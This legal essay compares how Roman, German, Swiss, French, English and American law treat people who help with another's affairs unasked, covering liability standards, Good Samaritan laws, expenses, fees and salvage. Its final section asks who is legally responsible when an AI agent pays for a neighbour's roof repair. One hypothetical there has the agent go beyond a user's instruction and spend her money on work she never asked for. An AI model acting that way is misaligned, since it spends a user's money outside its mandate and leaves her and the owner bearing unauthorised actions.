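A case that Paul takes from Julian shows how this worked with money. A man died owing fifty gold coins to a creditor, who then looked after the estate. The creditor spent ten coins on it, sold some of its property for a hundred and put the hundred in a chest, from which they disappeared through no fault of his. Julian asked whether the creditor had a good reason to be keeping the coins. If he should already have used them to pay the estate's debts, including the one owed to him, he had to make good the hundred,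 less the ten he had spent. If he was holding them because the estate's land might otherwise be forfeited for taxes, the heir bore the loss and still owed him sixty, the original debt plus his expenses. The creditor could therefore be liable for an accidental loss if he was at fault for leaving the money exposed to it.

Some interveners deserve a lighter standard. Labeo thought that a friend who stepped in out of affection, to stop a man's property from being sold, should be liable only for fraud, and Ulpian called this opinion equitable. In German law, the lighter standard depends on danger rather than friendship. Under section 680, an intervener who means to ward off imminent danger to the principal is liable only for intent and gross negligence, meaning carelessness that anyone should have recognised as serious. The Federal Ministry of Justice's translation heads this section "Agency of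 necessity", but it is unrelated to the English doctrine of that name and gives her no power to bind the principal. If she ties the tarpaulin down badly in a gale, she isn't liable for the wet bedroom, but she probably is liable for the harm caused by laying it over the flue of a lit boiler.

The German test improves on Labeo's because an emergency is easier to prove in court than a friend's affection. An emergency also explains why someone made a mistake she would not have made with more time, whereas a devoted friend can do as much damage as a stranger. But the German test protects people who caused their own haste, unless courts treat causing it as gross negligence in itself.

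Other interveners face a stricter standard. Pomponius reports Proculus's opinion that a manager should sometimes be liable even for accidents, if he did a kind of business for the absent man that the man had not done before, such as buying slaves. Any profit went to the absent man and any loss stayed with the manager, but if there were both, the absent man had to offset the losses against the profits.

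Section 678 also makes the intervener liable for all the resulting damage, however carefully she works, if she ought to have realised that the owner would object to her taking on the affair. If he has told her never to let anyone onto the roof, and a sound ladder slips and breaks a window, she pays for the window. The Swiss rule, in droit-bilingue.ch's *Federal Act on the Amendment of the Swiss Civil Code* (1911), also covers chance events, but she can avoid liability by proving that the damage would have happened without her. The Swiss rule doesn't apply if the owner's prohibition was itself immoral or illegal.

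| | Germany | Switzerland | France | DCFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual standard | Ordinary care | Liable for negligence | Care of a reasonable person | Reasonable care, and liable only for a risk she created, increased or deliberately prolonged |
| Averting danger | Imminent danger: intent and gross negligence only | Imminent damage: a court judges her more leniently | No separate rule, but a court may reduce damages | No separate rule, but liability falls or disappears where that is fair |
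| Acting against the owner's will | All resulting damage, if she should have recognised his will | Also chance events, if his will was recognisable | Outside the article if he opposed her | Outside these rules if she should have known, unless he approves afterwards |

The German rules for emergencies and for unwelcome help can conflict. If a neighbour steps in during a storm and misjudges what the owner would have wanted, section 678 seems to make her liable for all the resulting damage. Section 680, the emergency rule, can be read as protecting her from that liability too, unless her misjudgement was grossly negligent. This is the better reading, because a storm leaves her as little time to think about his wishes as to do the work carefully.

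French law and the DCFR give the judge more discretion. Article 1301-1 lets a French court reduce the damages an intervener owes "depending on the circumstances". The old article 1374 referred to the circumstances that led her to take on the affair, so the new wording seems to let the court consider later events as well. Under the DCFR, a court can reduce her liability, even to nothing, if that is fair and reasonable, and her reasons for acting count in her favour.

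A fixed threshold lets a helper know before she climbs the ladder when she would be liable. But it also means that the German owner gets full compensation for his ruined bedroom if she was grossly careless and nothing if she was only slightly careless. A French judge can split the loss, which is fairer to two people who meant well, but the helper learns her share only after a lawsuit.

The owner can also release her. Pomponius held that if the owner approves what she did, he can't sue her for having done it badly, unless she acted in bad faith. He can still demand the money she collected for him. An owner should therefore inspect her work before he approves it.

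### The careless rescuer at common law

At common law, a stranger who sees the owner bleeding at the foot of his stairs generally has no duty to help him. Some American states have passed statutes that punish people for not helping, which Kaufman's *Bad Samaritan Laws Database* calls "Bad Samaritan laws." Where no such statute applies, the stranger risks a lawsuit only if she stops to help.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965) sets out the usual rules. Section 323 covers anyone who undertakes a service that she should recognise as necessary to protect another person or his things. She is liable for physical harm caused by her failure to take reasonable care if that failure increased the risk of harm, or if he was harmed because he relied on her. Section 324 covers someone who takes charge of a helpless person. She must take reasonable care of him while he is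 in her charge, and she may stop helping only if that doesn't leave him worse off than when she took charge.

The DCFR's limit to risks that the intervener created, increased or deliberately prolonged resembles section 323. The French duty to carry on is much more demanding than section 324. If the woman next door puts a blanket over the injured man and goes home, she has probably left him no worse off, and an American court might find that she owes him nothing. A French court could ask why she didn't stay until the ambulance came. The two approaches differ less if passers-by saw her kneeling beside him and drove on. He has then lost other help because of her, as in Ulpian's case, and a court could reasonably find that she left him worse off.

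Critics have long complained that these rules treat a clumsy helper worse than a person who does nothing. All fifty American states have responded with Good Samaritan statutes, which protect emergency helpers from liability for ordinary negligence. A typical version, which Nolo's *Good Samaritan Laws at the Scene of a Car Accident* reproduces, covers a health professional who "in good faith lends emergency care or assistance without compensation". It does not protect against liability for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, so its threshold for liability is close to the German one. Some states protect only licensed professionals, while others protect anyone who helps.

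These statutes generally don't cover a rescuer who already had a duty to act, such as a doctor on call. *Good Samaritan Laws*, a guide for clinicians, explains that they are meant to encourage bystanders, and someone who has to help anyway needs no encouragement. The text of section 680 of the BGB doesn't exclude such rescuers, and it protects people who save property as well as people who give first aid. The woman with the tarpaulin is therefore better protected in Germany than under the typical American statute, which was written with roadside accidents in mind.

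### Whether lighter liability invites careless help

Supporters of these laws expect them to lead to more help, but opponents worry that the help will also be worse, because people who won't have to pay for their mistakes have less reason to avoid them.

Fear of a lawsuit seems to hold people back. In a Chinese survey, *Public Knowledge and Attitudes towards Bystander Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation in China*, 98.7% of respondents said they would perform CPR on a family member, but only 76.3% would do it for a stranger. More respondents worried about legal trouble when helping strangers (53.2%) than about not knowing how to perform CPR (44.4%). The fear of being sued may exceed the risk. LSU's *Good Samaritan Laws* calls the danger of such lawsuits a myth that some American doctors used as an excuse, since the common law and social policy already protected them before the statutes.

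It is less clear whether the statutes remove this fear. Waisman (2013), in *Negligence, Responsibility, and the Clumsy Samaritan*, notes that critics say the statutes fail to encourage volunteers. But UNC School of Medicine's *Is There a Doctor in the House* reports a study in which doctors who knew more about Good Samaritan laws were more likely to have helped, though this may be because doctors who have helped, or expect to, look up the law. Horwitz and Mead (2009), in *Letting Good Deeds Go Unpunished*, found a large positive correlation across American states between legal immunity for volunteers and the amount of volunteering. This evidence is broader, but it concerns charity volunteers, who have time to consider the legal risk.

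*Survival After Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Before and After Legislation for Bystander CPR* covers 13,751 cardiac arrests that other people witnessed between 2010 and 2022. Bystanders gave CPR in 4.1% of cases before the law and 18.7% afterwards. Emergency dispatchers also began to talk more callers through CPR, but that explains very little of the increase, since the rate still rises from about 4.0% to 16.7% even without the cases where dispatchers gave instructions. Training and public attitudes may also have changed over the thirteen years, so we can't attribute the whole increase to the law.

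In the same study, the share of patients whose hearts restarted before they reached hospital rose from 0.9% to 7.2%, which would be unlikely if many of the new helpers were reckless. But cardiac arrest is a poor test of the opponents' worry, because the patient will almost certainly die without help, so even bad CPR can hardly make things worse. A bystander who drags a man with a broken neck out of a car that isn't on fire can do serious harm, and such cases aren't counted in any of these studies.

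Without direct evidence on whether Good Samaritan laws make people careless, one has to reason from how the laws work. They can do so only if people know about them, and *A 5-year change of knowledge and willingness by sampled respondents* found that South Korea's law is not well known. Research in other fields hasn't settled whether the threat of a lawsuit makes people more careful. The people a statute persuades to help are probably those who were worried about the consequences, who are not an obviously reckless group. A rescuer who ignores an obvious danger also remains liable under nearly all of these rules.

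Immunity is harder to defend when better help is close. If an ambulance is two minutes away, encouraging an untrained neighbour to try something difficult has little benefit and could seriously harm the patient. *A Summary of Public Access Defibrillation Laws, United States, 2010* describes a standard recommended by the American Heart Association that allows for this, because it would protect lay rescuers who act as a reasonable person with the same training would. An untrained person acting reasonably would use a defibrillator, which the same survey says untrained people can do safely, but would not attempt surgery. But someone who meets this standard was hardly negligent to begin with, so the immunity gives her little beyond reassurance.

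The more the law protects a rescuer from liability, the less the injured person can recover. If a well-meaning but careless stranger makes his injury worse, he could recover damages under an ordinary negligence rule but not under a Good Samaritan statute, although he had even less choice about the rescue than she did. Waisman looks for a fairness argument that could justify this result even if the statutes don't encourage anyone to help. Such an argument is strongest when the rescuer had seconds to act and made a mistake that many careful people would have made. It weakens the longer she had to think. A French judge can take that time into account when setting damages, but a statute with a single threshold doesn't allow this.

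## Who pays for unasked help

Once the woman next door has accounted to the owner for what she did, she may ask him for the price of the tarpaulin, a fee for her time, or compensation for the wrist she broke. Civil-law countries mostly agree that she can recover the price of the tarpaulin, but they disagree about the fee and the injury. English law normally gives her nothing, because a stranger can't create a debt by spending money on someone's property without his knowledge.

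### Expenses when the help fails

If her help was justified, section 683 of the German Civil Code (BGB) gives her the same right to expenses as a person with a mandate. Under section 670, in the title *Mandate, contract for the management of the affairs of another*, that right covers expenses that the person acting "may consider to be necessary in the circumstances". So if the wind carries off the tarpaulin an hour after she has tied it down properly, the owner still has to pay her for it.

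Article 422 of the Swiss Code of Obligations (1911), under *Agency in the principal's best interests*, expressly lets a careful intervener claim even if she didn't achieve what she intended. The owner must also pay her interest and take over any debts she reasonably incurred.

German law applies two standards to a helper's claim for expenses. Whether she was right to step in depends on what the owner really wanted, even if she had no way of knowing it. If she was right, she can recover any expense that a sensible person in her position would have thought necessary.

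In Scott's translation, the Roman jurist Gaius describes a manager who buys grain or wine for the household's slaves and then loses it in a fire. He can recover the price unless he was to blame for the fire. Another jurist, Paul, adds that a manager who spends more than he should have can recover only the proper amount.

The third-century jurist Modestinus considered a case about two brothers who owned a piece of unproductive land. The elder put up large buildings on it and wanted his brother to contribute to the cost because the land was now worth more. Modestinus rejected the claim because nobody had needed the buildings and the elder brother had built them for pleasure.

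He also refused a claim by a man who had brought up his niece out of affection for his sister. Section 685 of the German Civil Code similarly gives an intervener nothing if she didn't intend to ask for repayment. If there is doubt about whether maintenance between parents and children was a gift, a court presumes that it was. A neighbour who covers the roof as a favour can't bill the owner later because they have fallen out.

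### The account for the lost hundred

Paul's case about a creditor who looked after his dead debtor's estate shows how expenses fit into a full account. The creditor had lent the dead man 50 gold coins and spent 10 on the estate. He sold some of its property for 100, which he kept in a chest and lost. He recovers the 60 he had lent and spent if he had a good reason to hold the 100, but he must pay the heir 90 if he should have used it to pay the estate's debts.

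Paul doesn't explain what happens to the loan when the creditor has to pay the 90. If the heir still owes him 50, the creditor ends up paying 40. The estate would have had the same amount left if he had managed it properly and taken 10 for his expenses and 50 for his loan out of the 100. If the loan counts as paid, the heir ends up with 90, which is 50 more than good management would have left him. The first reading seems better, because the creditor then receives 60 if he isn't liable and pays 40 if he is, a difference equal to the 100 coins that disappeared.

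Paul gives him credit in either case for the 10 coins he usefully spent on the estate, even though he may have been wrong to leave the money in a chest.

### When the help was not justified

Under section 684 of the German Civil Code, an intervener who was not justified in acting can recover only what the owner gained. If the owner ratifies the intervention, the intervener can claim her expenses. The Digest sets the same limit for someone who meddles for his own profit, and Labeo would not let him recover his losses because he had acted in bad faith.

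The gain can be hard to value. Suppose the neighbour on the other side, who has always disliked the owner's green shutters, spends £900 having them painted white while the owner is away. An estate agent thinks the house is now worth £500 more, but the owner liked the shutters green and has no plans to sell. Lorenz (1999), in *Geschäftsführung ohne Auftrag (GoA)*, notes that the principles on imposed enrichment, meaning benefits a person never asked for, apply here. A common way to apply them is to ask what the work is worth to this particular owner. On that approach he owes nothing for the shutters, though that might change if he sold the house at the higher price.

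If unjustified help fails, the owner owes nothing because the owner has gained nothing. Whether the help was justified therefore determines who bears the risk of failure, as well as how much the owner pays if the help succeeds.

### Fees for professionals

The Roman manager worked unpaid, but a professional who helps in an emergency may expect a fee. Jansen describes two conflicting principles. Nobody should have to pay for a service he never agreed to buy, but people shouldn't accept some services, especially professional help in an emergency, without paying. In the twentieth century many European courts began awarding professionals a fee. French and German judges later became stricter, mainly because of unwanted medical services and people who search for missing heirs without a mandate.

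Section 683 covers only expenses, and someone who gives only their time hasn't spent anything. German courts nevertheless treat the usual fee as an expense if the intervener does that kind of work for a living. Lorenz explains that a German mandate is unpaid, so anyone who accepts one has agreed to work for nothing, but an intervener has not. This argument would also support a fee for amateurs, and an accountant who ties down the tarpaulin helps the owner as much as a roofer would. But a roofer has probably turned down paid work to do the job, and a court can easily find out what she charges.

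In the Bundesgerichtshof's *Geschäftsführung ohne Auftrag* (2011), an undertaker had taken in the body of a man who had lived apart from his wife. The widow and one of the man's daughters told the undertaker they couldn't pay for a funeral, and they reached no agreement with him. He buried the man anyway and billed the widow. Two lower courts dismissed his claim, but the Bundesgerichtshof awarded him €2,470.63, including his usual fee.

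The widow had a statutory duty to arrange a burial within nine days, so section 679, which covers duties in the public interest, overrode her refusal. Because the undertaker knew she had little money, he could charge only for a simple funeral. Her poverty was no defence, because the welfare office has to cover the cost for relatives who can't reasonably be expected to bear it. The judges pointed out that the undertaker couldn't apply to the welfare office himself. If the widow had owed him nothing, she would have had nothing to claim from the office, and he would have had to bear the cost of a job the public needed done.

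Heir-hunters do worse than this when they trace people who don't know they have inherited something, hoping to earn a share of the estate. In the Bundesgerichtshof's *Vergütung des Erbenermittlers* (2014), some brothers had hired an heir-hunter to prove that an estate was theirs, and paid him out of it. The brothers turned out not to be the heirs, and the real heirs sued him for the money and won. The court valued the dispute at €66,119.56. He had no claim against the real heirs for managing their affairs, because the court had refused such claims from heir-hunters since 1999 and he had in any case been working for the brothers. The court reasoned in 1999 that a person who works in the hope of a contract takes the risk that nobody will sign one.

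The undertaker got a fee from someone who had refused to hire him, while heir-hunters get nothing from the heirs they find, even though the heirs end up richer. The difference makes sense because a burial can't wait, but an heir-hunter has time to write to the heirs and offer his information at a price. That information is awkward to sell, since the heirs may be able to find the estate themselves once they know the dead relative's name.

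Austria is more generous to heir-hunters, although its civil code is wary of intervention. Its supreme court (OGH 1996) held that an intervener who wants payment for his effort has to set out what he did, but needn't list his hours if his trade customarily charges a percentage of the client's gain. In 2014 and 2016, the court allowed heir-hunters their actual costs and fair pay for their labour, but no percentage of the estate.

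Public services may be unable to charge. In its 1963 decision on the forest fires, the Bundesgerichtshof accepted that an intervener has no claim if a statute requires her to help for free. A Hessian statute made firefighting free, except where the owner or occupier of a burning building had started the fire deliberately or through gross negligence. The appeal court had read the statute as protecting only owners and occupiers. That reading bound the Bundesgerichtshof, so the railway had to pay.

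### The rescuer's own injuries

It is harder to justify making the owner pay for a helper's injuries, such as a broken wrist, than for her expenses, such as a tarpaulin. *Ansprüche des geschädigten Retters bei Selbstgefährdung eines Bergsteigers* (2012) compares how Austrian, German and Japanese law treat someone who gets hurt while rescuing a careless or reckless mountaineer. According to the article, all three repay the rescuer's expenses, but none has an explicit provision on her injuries.

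German courts fill the gap by counting some injuries as expenses. Lorenz traces the idea to a rule requiring commercial partnerships to cover losses their partners suffered in running the business. A rescuer who goes into a burning house accepts the risk of burns to help the person inside, much as she accepts the cost of a tarpaulin.

In 1962 the Bundesgerichtshof applied this reasoning to a driver who had swerved to avoid a cyclist and crashed. He could claim from the cyclist if he showed that he wouldn't have been liable for a collision because it would have been unavoidable for him. Otherwise he had swerved partly to avoid liability himself. Even then he could claim only reasonable compensation, not his full loss, because his car had contributed to the danger. A 2002 reform made drivers liable for nearly all such collisions, short of force majeure, which leaves little room for the claim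 today. The case was an odd use of negotiorum gestio, since a driver with half a second to react hardly decides to manage someone else's affairs.

A rescuer must also take care of herself. A helper who was hurt at the scene of an accident sued someone other than the person he had helped. The Bundesgerichtshof said that he should avoid injury as far as possible, but that a court must allow for his situation and his concern for the victim. If a rescuer instead sues the person she rescued, only her own gross negligence or intent counts against her.

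The Swiss and Austrian rules leave more to the judge. Article 422 of the Swiss Code of Obligations lets a court decide how much to compensate the intervener for damage other than her expenses. In Austria, the OGH (1995) likewise gives an emergency helper fair compensation according to the circumstances. If a social insurer has already paid for the helper's treatment, it can take over her claim.

Jansen objects that all such claims make the victim strictly liable for the risks of his own rescue. The rescuer usually chose to help and could judge the danger, whereas the victim may have done nothing wrong and had no choice. The common law makes the victim pay only if he was responsible for the danger, so a reckless mountaineer may have to compensate his rescuer, but a man whose roof blew off in a storm does not have to. Jansen argues that a country that wants to protect rescuers should do so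 through social insurance, as European legislatures increasingly have.

One argument for making the owner pay is that a builder's price would have included insurance for her workers. An owner who gets the same work from a neighbour for free avoids that cost, and the neighbour carries the risk. This is a fair argument for paying the neighbour something, but a builder spreads the risk over hundreds of jobs, whereas the owner would have to pay for one fall that might leave his neighbour unable to work again. For serious injuries, Jansen's solution is clearly better. The Swiss approach still seems reasonable for a torn coat or a cracked phone, which no social insurer is likely to cover.

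### What a bailee can charge

English law more readily reimburses people who are left holding someone else's goods. In *Great Northern Railway Co v Swaffield* (1874), as the UK Supreme Court recounts it, Mr Swaffield sent his horse by train to Sandy. It arrived late at night, and the railway company put it in a livery stable. He didn't collect it the next morning, and refused to give instructions unless the company accepted responsibility for all storage and delivery since the horse's arrival. After four months the company took the horse to his farm and sued him for the stable's charges. The company won, although there had been no emergency and he had been easy to reach throughout.

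An agent who signs a contract in the owner's name gives him a creditor he didn't choose, so she has to ask him first if possible. The railway company wanted only to recover its own money. It had a legal duty to take reasonable care of the horse even after the contract of carriage had ended, and that required spending money. Mr Swaffield could have stopped the bill from growing at any time by fetching the horse. If the company had needed to prove that it couldn't reach him, he could have kept his horse at the company's expense by answering its letters.

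In the case of the Manila salvors, *China Pacific SA v Food Corpn of India (The Winson)*, Lord Diplock said that a bailee must take the care of the goods that a man of ordinary prudence would take of his own, and that one who does so has "a correlative right to charge the owner". The wheat would have deteriorated in the open, so the salvors had to pay for covered storage. The owners' silence was enough to make them liable, because clear instructions would have released the salvors from further responsibility. A stranger who takes in goods she has no duty to look after doesn't have this right, and Lord Diplock expressly excluded her.

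The principle covers expenses, but it is less certain that a bailee can charge for her own services. The main authority is *Cargo ex Argos* (1873), about a shipment of petroleum from London to Le Havre during the Franco-Prussian War. The port was full of munitions, and the authorities wouldn't let anyone land a flammable cargo. The master unloaded it into small boats in the outer harbour, but the shippers made no arrangements to collect it. He waited as long as the authorities allowed and then took it back to London. The shipowners recovered freight for the return voyage, which went well beyond repaying their expenses. But the judges relied on the master's authority in an emergency, and said he wouldn't have had that authority if he could have obtained instructions.

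*The Kos* (2012) extended the bailee's claim to a case with no emergency. Petrobras, the Brazilian oil company, had hired a very large tanker for about three years and missed a monthly payment. The owners ended the hire, as they were entitled to, when the ship had just loaded part of a cargo in Brazil. Petrobras spent a day and a half trying to change their minds before it agreed to take the oil back. The ship was stuck for 2.64 days, when one day would have been enough. The owners claimed the cost of fuel and hire at the market rate, which was much higher than the contract rate.

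The Court of Appeal had allowed the owners only the cost of the fuel they used in unloading the oil. The UK Supreme Court awarded them market hire for the whole 2.64 days and the cost of all the fuel. Most of the judges relied on a clause in which Petrobras had promised to cover the consequences of its orders, including the order to load. Lord Sumption added that the owners would also have won as bailees, because they had received the oil under a contract that had since ended, still had a duty to look after it, and had no reasonable alternative to keeping it on board until they could unload it. He regarded the income the ship could have earned elsewhere while it waited as "a true cost".

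Allsop (2013) argues in *Recent Charterparty Decisions* that this went significantly further than the earlier cases. *The Winson* concerned only expenses, and *Cargo ex Argos*, the one earlier case about payment for services, relied on emergency and agency. Petrobras had also conceded that the owners' costs and a reasonable fee came to the same amount, so nobody argued the point. Lord Sumption's reasoning is sound for a ship, because anyone can look up what a tanker earns in a day. It would be harder to apply to a woman storing an acquaintance's furniture in her spare room who says she might have found a lodger.

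### Paying strangers in America

Lorenzen wrote in *The Negotiorum Gestio in Roman and Modern Civil Law* that Anglo-American law entitles an intervener to payment only if she acted from a sense of duty and conferred a benefit for which the other person ought to pay. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment* (2011) gives more precise rules, which are more generous to strangers than English law is.

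Section 21 allows a claim by someone who takes "effective action" to protect another person's property, if it was reasonable to assume that the owner would want this done. She can claim the loss she prevented or a reasonable charge for her work, whichever is less. If covering the roof would normally cost $300 but the rain would have done only $200 of damage, she gets $200. If the tarpaulin blows away before the rain comes, she gets nothing, although she did the same work.

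Section 20 covers professional services that protect someone's life or health. The professional can recover a reasonable charge, whether or not the patient survives. The classic case is *Cotnam v Wisdom*, which the Supreme Court of Arkansas decided in 1907. A man named Harrison was thrown from a streetcar, and a bystander called two surgeons. They operated, but he died without regaining consciousness, and they sued his estate for their fee.

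The court held that the estate had to pay. Harrison couldn't have agreed to anything, so the judges openly treated the contract as a legal fiction. The surgeons didn't have to prove that the operation had helped him, because a skilful surgeon earns the usual price whatever the result. But the court ordered a new trial because the jury had heard that Harrison was well off. Doctors of the time commonly charged rich patients more, and a conscious patient could be taken to know this when he hired one. Harrison had hired nobody, so his wealth didn't affect what the work was worth.

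The contrast between the two sections is partly practical. A surveyor can estimate how much damage a tarpaulin prevented, but nobody can sensibly calculate what an extra hour of life was worth to Harrison. Most people would also want a surgeon to try when the odds are poor. These reasons don't fully explain why the careful neighbour bears the whole risk of a second gust of wind, which Gaius would have placed on the owner. Section 20 is also limited to professionals, so a passer-by who dives into a river to save a drowning man has no claim to a fee.

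### Rewards at sea

A salvor who saves a ship or its cargo can earn far more than her usual price. Under the 1989 Salvage Convention, a tribunal sets the reward based on the value of what she saved, the danger, her skill, her expenses, the time she took and other factors. The reward can't exceed the value of the property saved. If she saves nothing, she normally isn't paid, even for her expenses.

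The main exception is that a salvor who works on a ship that threatens to pollute the environment can recover her expenses even if the ship sinks. Without it, salvors would have little reason to try to save an old tanker that is worth less than the cost of saving it.

The owner or master can prevent a claim by forbidding the work, but only if the prohibition is both express and reasonable. A master who sends away a second tug because the first has the ship safely in tow owes the second nothing. If he refuses all help while the engine room floods, a salvor who goes ahead anyway may still earn a reward. Salvage law thus gives an owner's refusal less weight than German law does, since section 679 overrides a refusal only for certain duties. A master who unreasonably refuses help usually endangers the crew and other people's cargo as well as the ship.

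Under the convention, a salvor cannot claim payment from the people whose lives she saves. She can claim only a fair share of the reward for any property saved in the same incident.

### The same rescue under each rule

Suppose the absent owner also keeps a small boat worth £6,000, and the woman next door runs a boatyard. During the storm she spends £400 on rope, fuel and a hired pump trying to save it. She usually charges £1,000 for this kind of job, including those expenses. Either she saves the boat undamaged, or she does everything properly and it is still a total loss.

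Unless the table says otherwise, nobody could reach the owner, and he would have wanted her to try. In the bailee case, the boat was still in her yard after a storage contract had ended. In the salvage case, it was adrift at sea. The row on medical care replaces her with a doctor who treats the unconscious owner and also usually charges £1,000.

| Rule | The help works | The help fails |
|---|---|---|
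| Roman law | £400 | £400 |
| Germany, professional | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| Germany, amateur | £400 | £400 |
| Germany, against the owner's will (section 684) | What he has gained | Nothing |
| Switzerland (article 422) | £400 with interest | £400 with interest |
| England, stranger on land | Nothing | Nothing |
| England, bailee | £400, and perhaps £1,000 after *The Kos* | The same |
| United States, property (section 21) | £1,000 | Nothing |
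| United States, medical care (section 20) | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| Salvage | A reward of up to £6,000 | Nothing |

If the boat had been in less danger and she had prevented only £700 of damage, she would get £700 under the American rule in section 21, while a German court could still award her £1,000.

### The bargain they could not make

In *Salvors, Finders, Good Samaritans, and Other Rescuers* (1978), the economist William Landes and the legal scholar Richard Posner analyze many of these rules as hypothetical bargains. The owner and the woman at the boatyard would have agreed on a price if the rescue was worth more to him than it cost her, so a court can order him to pay roughly that price.

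In its simplest form, the test is C < P × L, where C is the cost of the rescue, L is the loss the owner faces, and P is the probability that the rescue prevents it. Her work on the boat costs £1,000, counting her time, and the loss would be £6,000, so the rescue is worth attempting if it has more than a one in six chance of success.

A reward that depends on success has to be larger than one paid regardless. Suppose, with the same numbers, that the attempt has a one in two chance of success, so it is worth £3,000 to the owner. A German court would give the helper £1,000 whatever happened, which covers her costs. Under section 21 she would get £1,000 only if she succeeded, or £500 on average, so she would lose money by helping. A salvor with the same costs and odds would need £2,000 for each success to break even. Salvage rewards can be that high, and they have to be if firms are to keep tugs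 and crews waiting for ships in trouble.

English law gives nothing to a stranger who helps someone on land, so it relies on kindness. Landes and Posner think this can make sense, because many people will help without payment when the cost to them is small, and lawsuits over small sums are expensive. Relying on kindness works less well for surgeons and salvage firms, whose costs are higher and who face emergencies regularly.

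The economic account fits less well when the parties could talk to each other. Mr Swaffield and the railway company were in contact for four months, and the German undertaker met the widow before the funeral. One answer is that bargaining can also fail when neither side has anyone else to deal with. Swaffield could hold out because he knew the company was stuck with his horse. This explains his case fairly well, but the widow had said plainly that she couldn't pay, so she and the undertaker were unlikely to agree on any price. She owed him money because the public needs someone to bury the dead.

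A more serious objection is that repayment invites services nobody wants. The rescuer estimates P and L herself, and because she hopes to be paid, she has a reason to overestimate them. She also doesn't know what the boat is worth to its owner, who may have been planning to scrap it. A boatyard that could charge its full rate for every failed rescue would have an incentive to look for boats in mild trouble. French and German judges became stricter in response to unwanted medical services and heir-hunters, which suggests that this does happen.

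The rules discourage unwarranted intervention in different ways. A salvor who gets nothing for failure has no reason to attempt hopeless rescues, and under section 21 the owner never pays more than he has saved. German law also compensates failed attempts, so it relies much more on requiring the intervention to match the owner's will. An amateur who can recover only her £400 makes no profit from helping, so she has little reason to invent an emergency. The risk is greatest with professionals who charge their full rate whatever the result, so a court has good reason to ask whether they could have telephoned the owner first.

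## Who the intervener is in law when an AI system acts

Suppose the woman next door is also away on the night of the storm, and an AI agent is watching her house. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools or accounts, as well as producing text. This one can use her cameras, telephone line and payment card, and one of the cameras overlooks the owner's roof. The agent rings the owner, gets no answer, and uses the neighbour's card to pay a firm £400 to cover the hole. The neighbour finds out the next morning.

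She wants her £400 back, and the owner wants to know who sent strangers onto his roof. A court must decide who the intervener was before it can apply the rules on unasked help to either of them.

### Why it isn't the AI system

An intervener has to account for money, pay damages and claim expenses, which an AI system can't do because it can't own anything or go to court. Jansen describes negotiorum gestio as a relationship between a principal and a person who acts for him. American agency law likewise requires both the principal and the agent to be persons, meaning human beings, organisations, governments or other entities that can hold rights and owe obligations. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) takes this definition from the current Restatement of Agency (2006). Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) asked more than twenty lawyers to discuss the subject, and its *Legal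 Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) also starts from the position that AI agents are not legal persons.

When Air Canada's customer service chatbot promised a passenger a price that the airline didn't want to honour, the airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable in 2024. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) think courts should not encourage such arguments, because companies will use their software's supposed independence to limit their own liability.

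A legislature could make AI systems legal persons, as legislatures have done with companies. In *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, Seng and Tan (2021) report arguments for giving AI systems legal personality so that they can be agents in law. Seng and Tan saw a possible change of attitude in an Australian judge's decision to accept an AI system as an inventor, but an appeal court reversed it in 2022.

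Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that a court can treat what an AI system did as intentional for the purposes of a particular rule, and hold a human being or a company responsible, without making the AI a legal person. The law firm Jones Walker quotes their summary, "The AI is the means of attribution, not its target." This suits negotiorum gestio fairly well, because the owner of the roof needs someone he can sue, and a new kind of legal person without any money couldn't compensate him.

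### User, deployer or developer

The deployer is the person or firm that puts an AI system to use and decides what it may do. If the woman next door set up the AI agent herself, she is both its deployer and its user. If she subscribes to a house-watching service, the company that runs it is the deployer and she is only a user. The developer is whoever trained the underlying model.

Cheong and colleagues discuss a similar puzzle in *Agents Aren't Agents*, where they imagine a literary agency, LitAI, whose AI agents offer new authors' manuscripts to hundreds of publishers. They conclude that LitAI has to be the author's agent in law and take full responsibility for what the software does. The software can't be LitAI's subagent either, because a subagent must answer personally to the author and put the author's interests before LitAI's.

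On the same reasoning, the likely intervener is the house-watching company if it decided that its system should deal with damage to neighbouring houses, or the woman if she gave that instruction herself. If the company made the decision but the £400 came from her card, the company has spent nothing until it refunds her, so it has no obvious expense to claim from the owner.

The developer is the least likely intervener. It may have trained the model to be helpful, but it doesn't know about this roof and has spent nothing on it. It is more likely to be involved as the maker of a faulty product.

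### What the deployer has to intend

Negotiorum gestio requires that the intervener intend to act for someone else. Suppose the woman had told her AI agent to spend up to £500 making any storm-damaged house in the street safe if it couldn't reach the owner. She was asleep when the roof tore open, but she had already decided what should happen. Since German law covers an intervener who is mistaken about whose affair it is, it should also cover one whose instruction applies to whichever neighbour needs help.

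The Singapore contract case *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) also supports looking at what she intended when she gave the instruction. As IMDA describes it, a technical failure on a cryptocurrency exchange led a trader's program to sell ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange wanted to reverse the trades and argued that the trader had known they were a mistake. The majority looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program, found no such knowledge, and held that the trades were binding. The dissenting judge would have asked whether a reasonable trader who knew what was happening would necessarily have seen it as a serious error.

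That program followed fixed rules. An AI agent may do something that neither its programmer nor its user ever considered, and IMDA's group thought it was an open question whether the majority's approach would apply in that case. The approach works well enough for the woman's instruction about storm damage, because the AI agent did what she had told it. The approach would be much less convincing if she had told the AI agent only to protect her own house, and it had covered the roof next door because loose tiles might hit her greenhouse.

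In that case she may not be an intervener. A German court would first presume that she meant to act for the owner, because repairing his roof is plainly his affair. But her instructions and the time she first heard about the work would be good evidence that she didn't. If she didn't, she can't recover her expenses as an intervener and has to rely on unjust enrichment for whatever he gained. He can't hold her to an intervener's duties either, so he would need some other ground for demanding an explanation or the money from any old slates the firm sold.

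This is a poor result for the owner, since a deployer that never checks what its AI agents do would owe him less than one that does. Kolt quotes a similar objection to using ordinary agency law. A principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends on how much the principal controls the agent, so operators of AI systems could escape liability by not controlling them.

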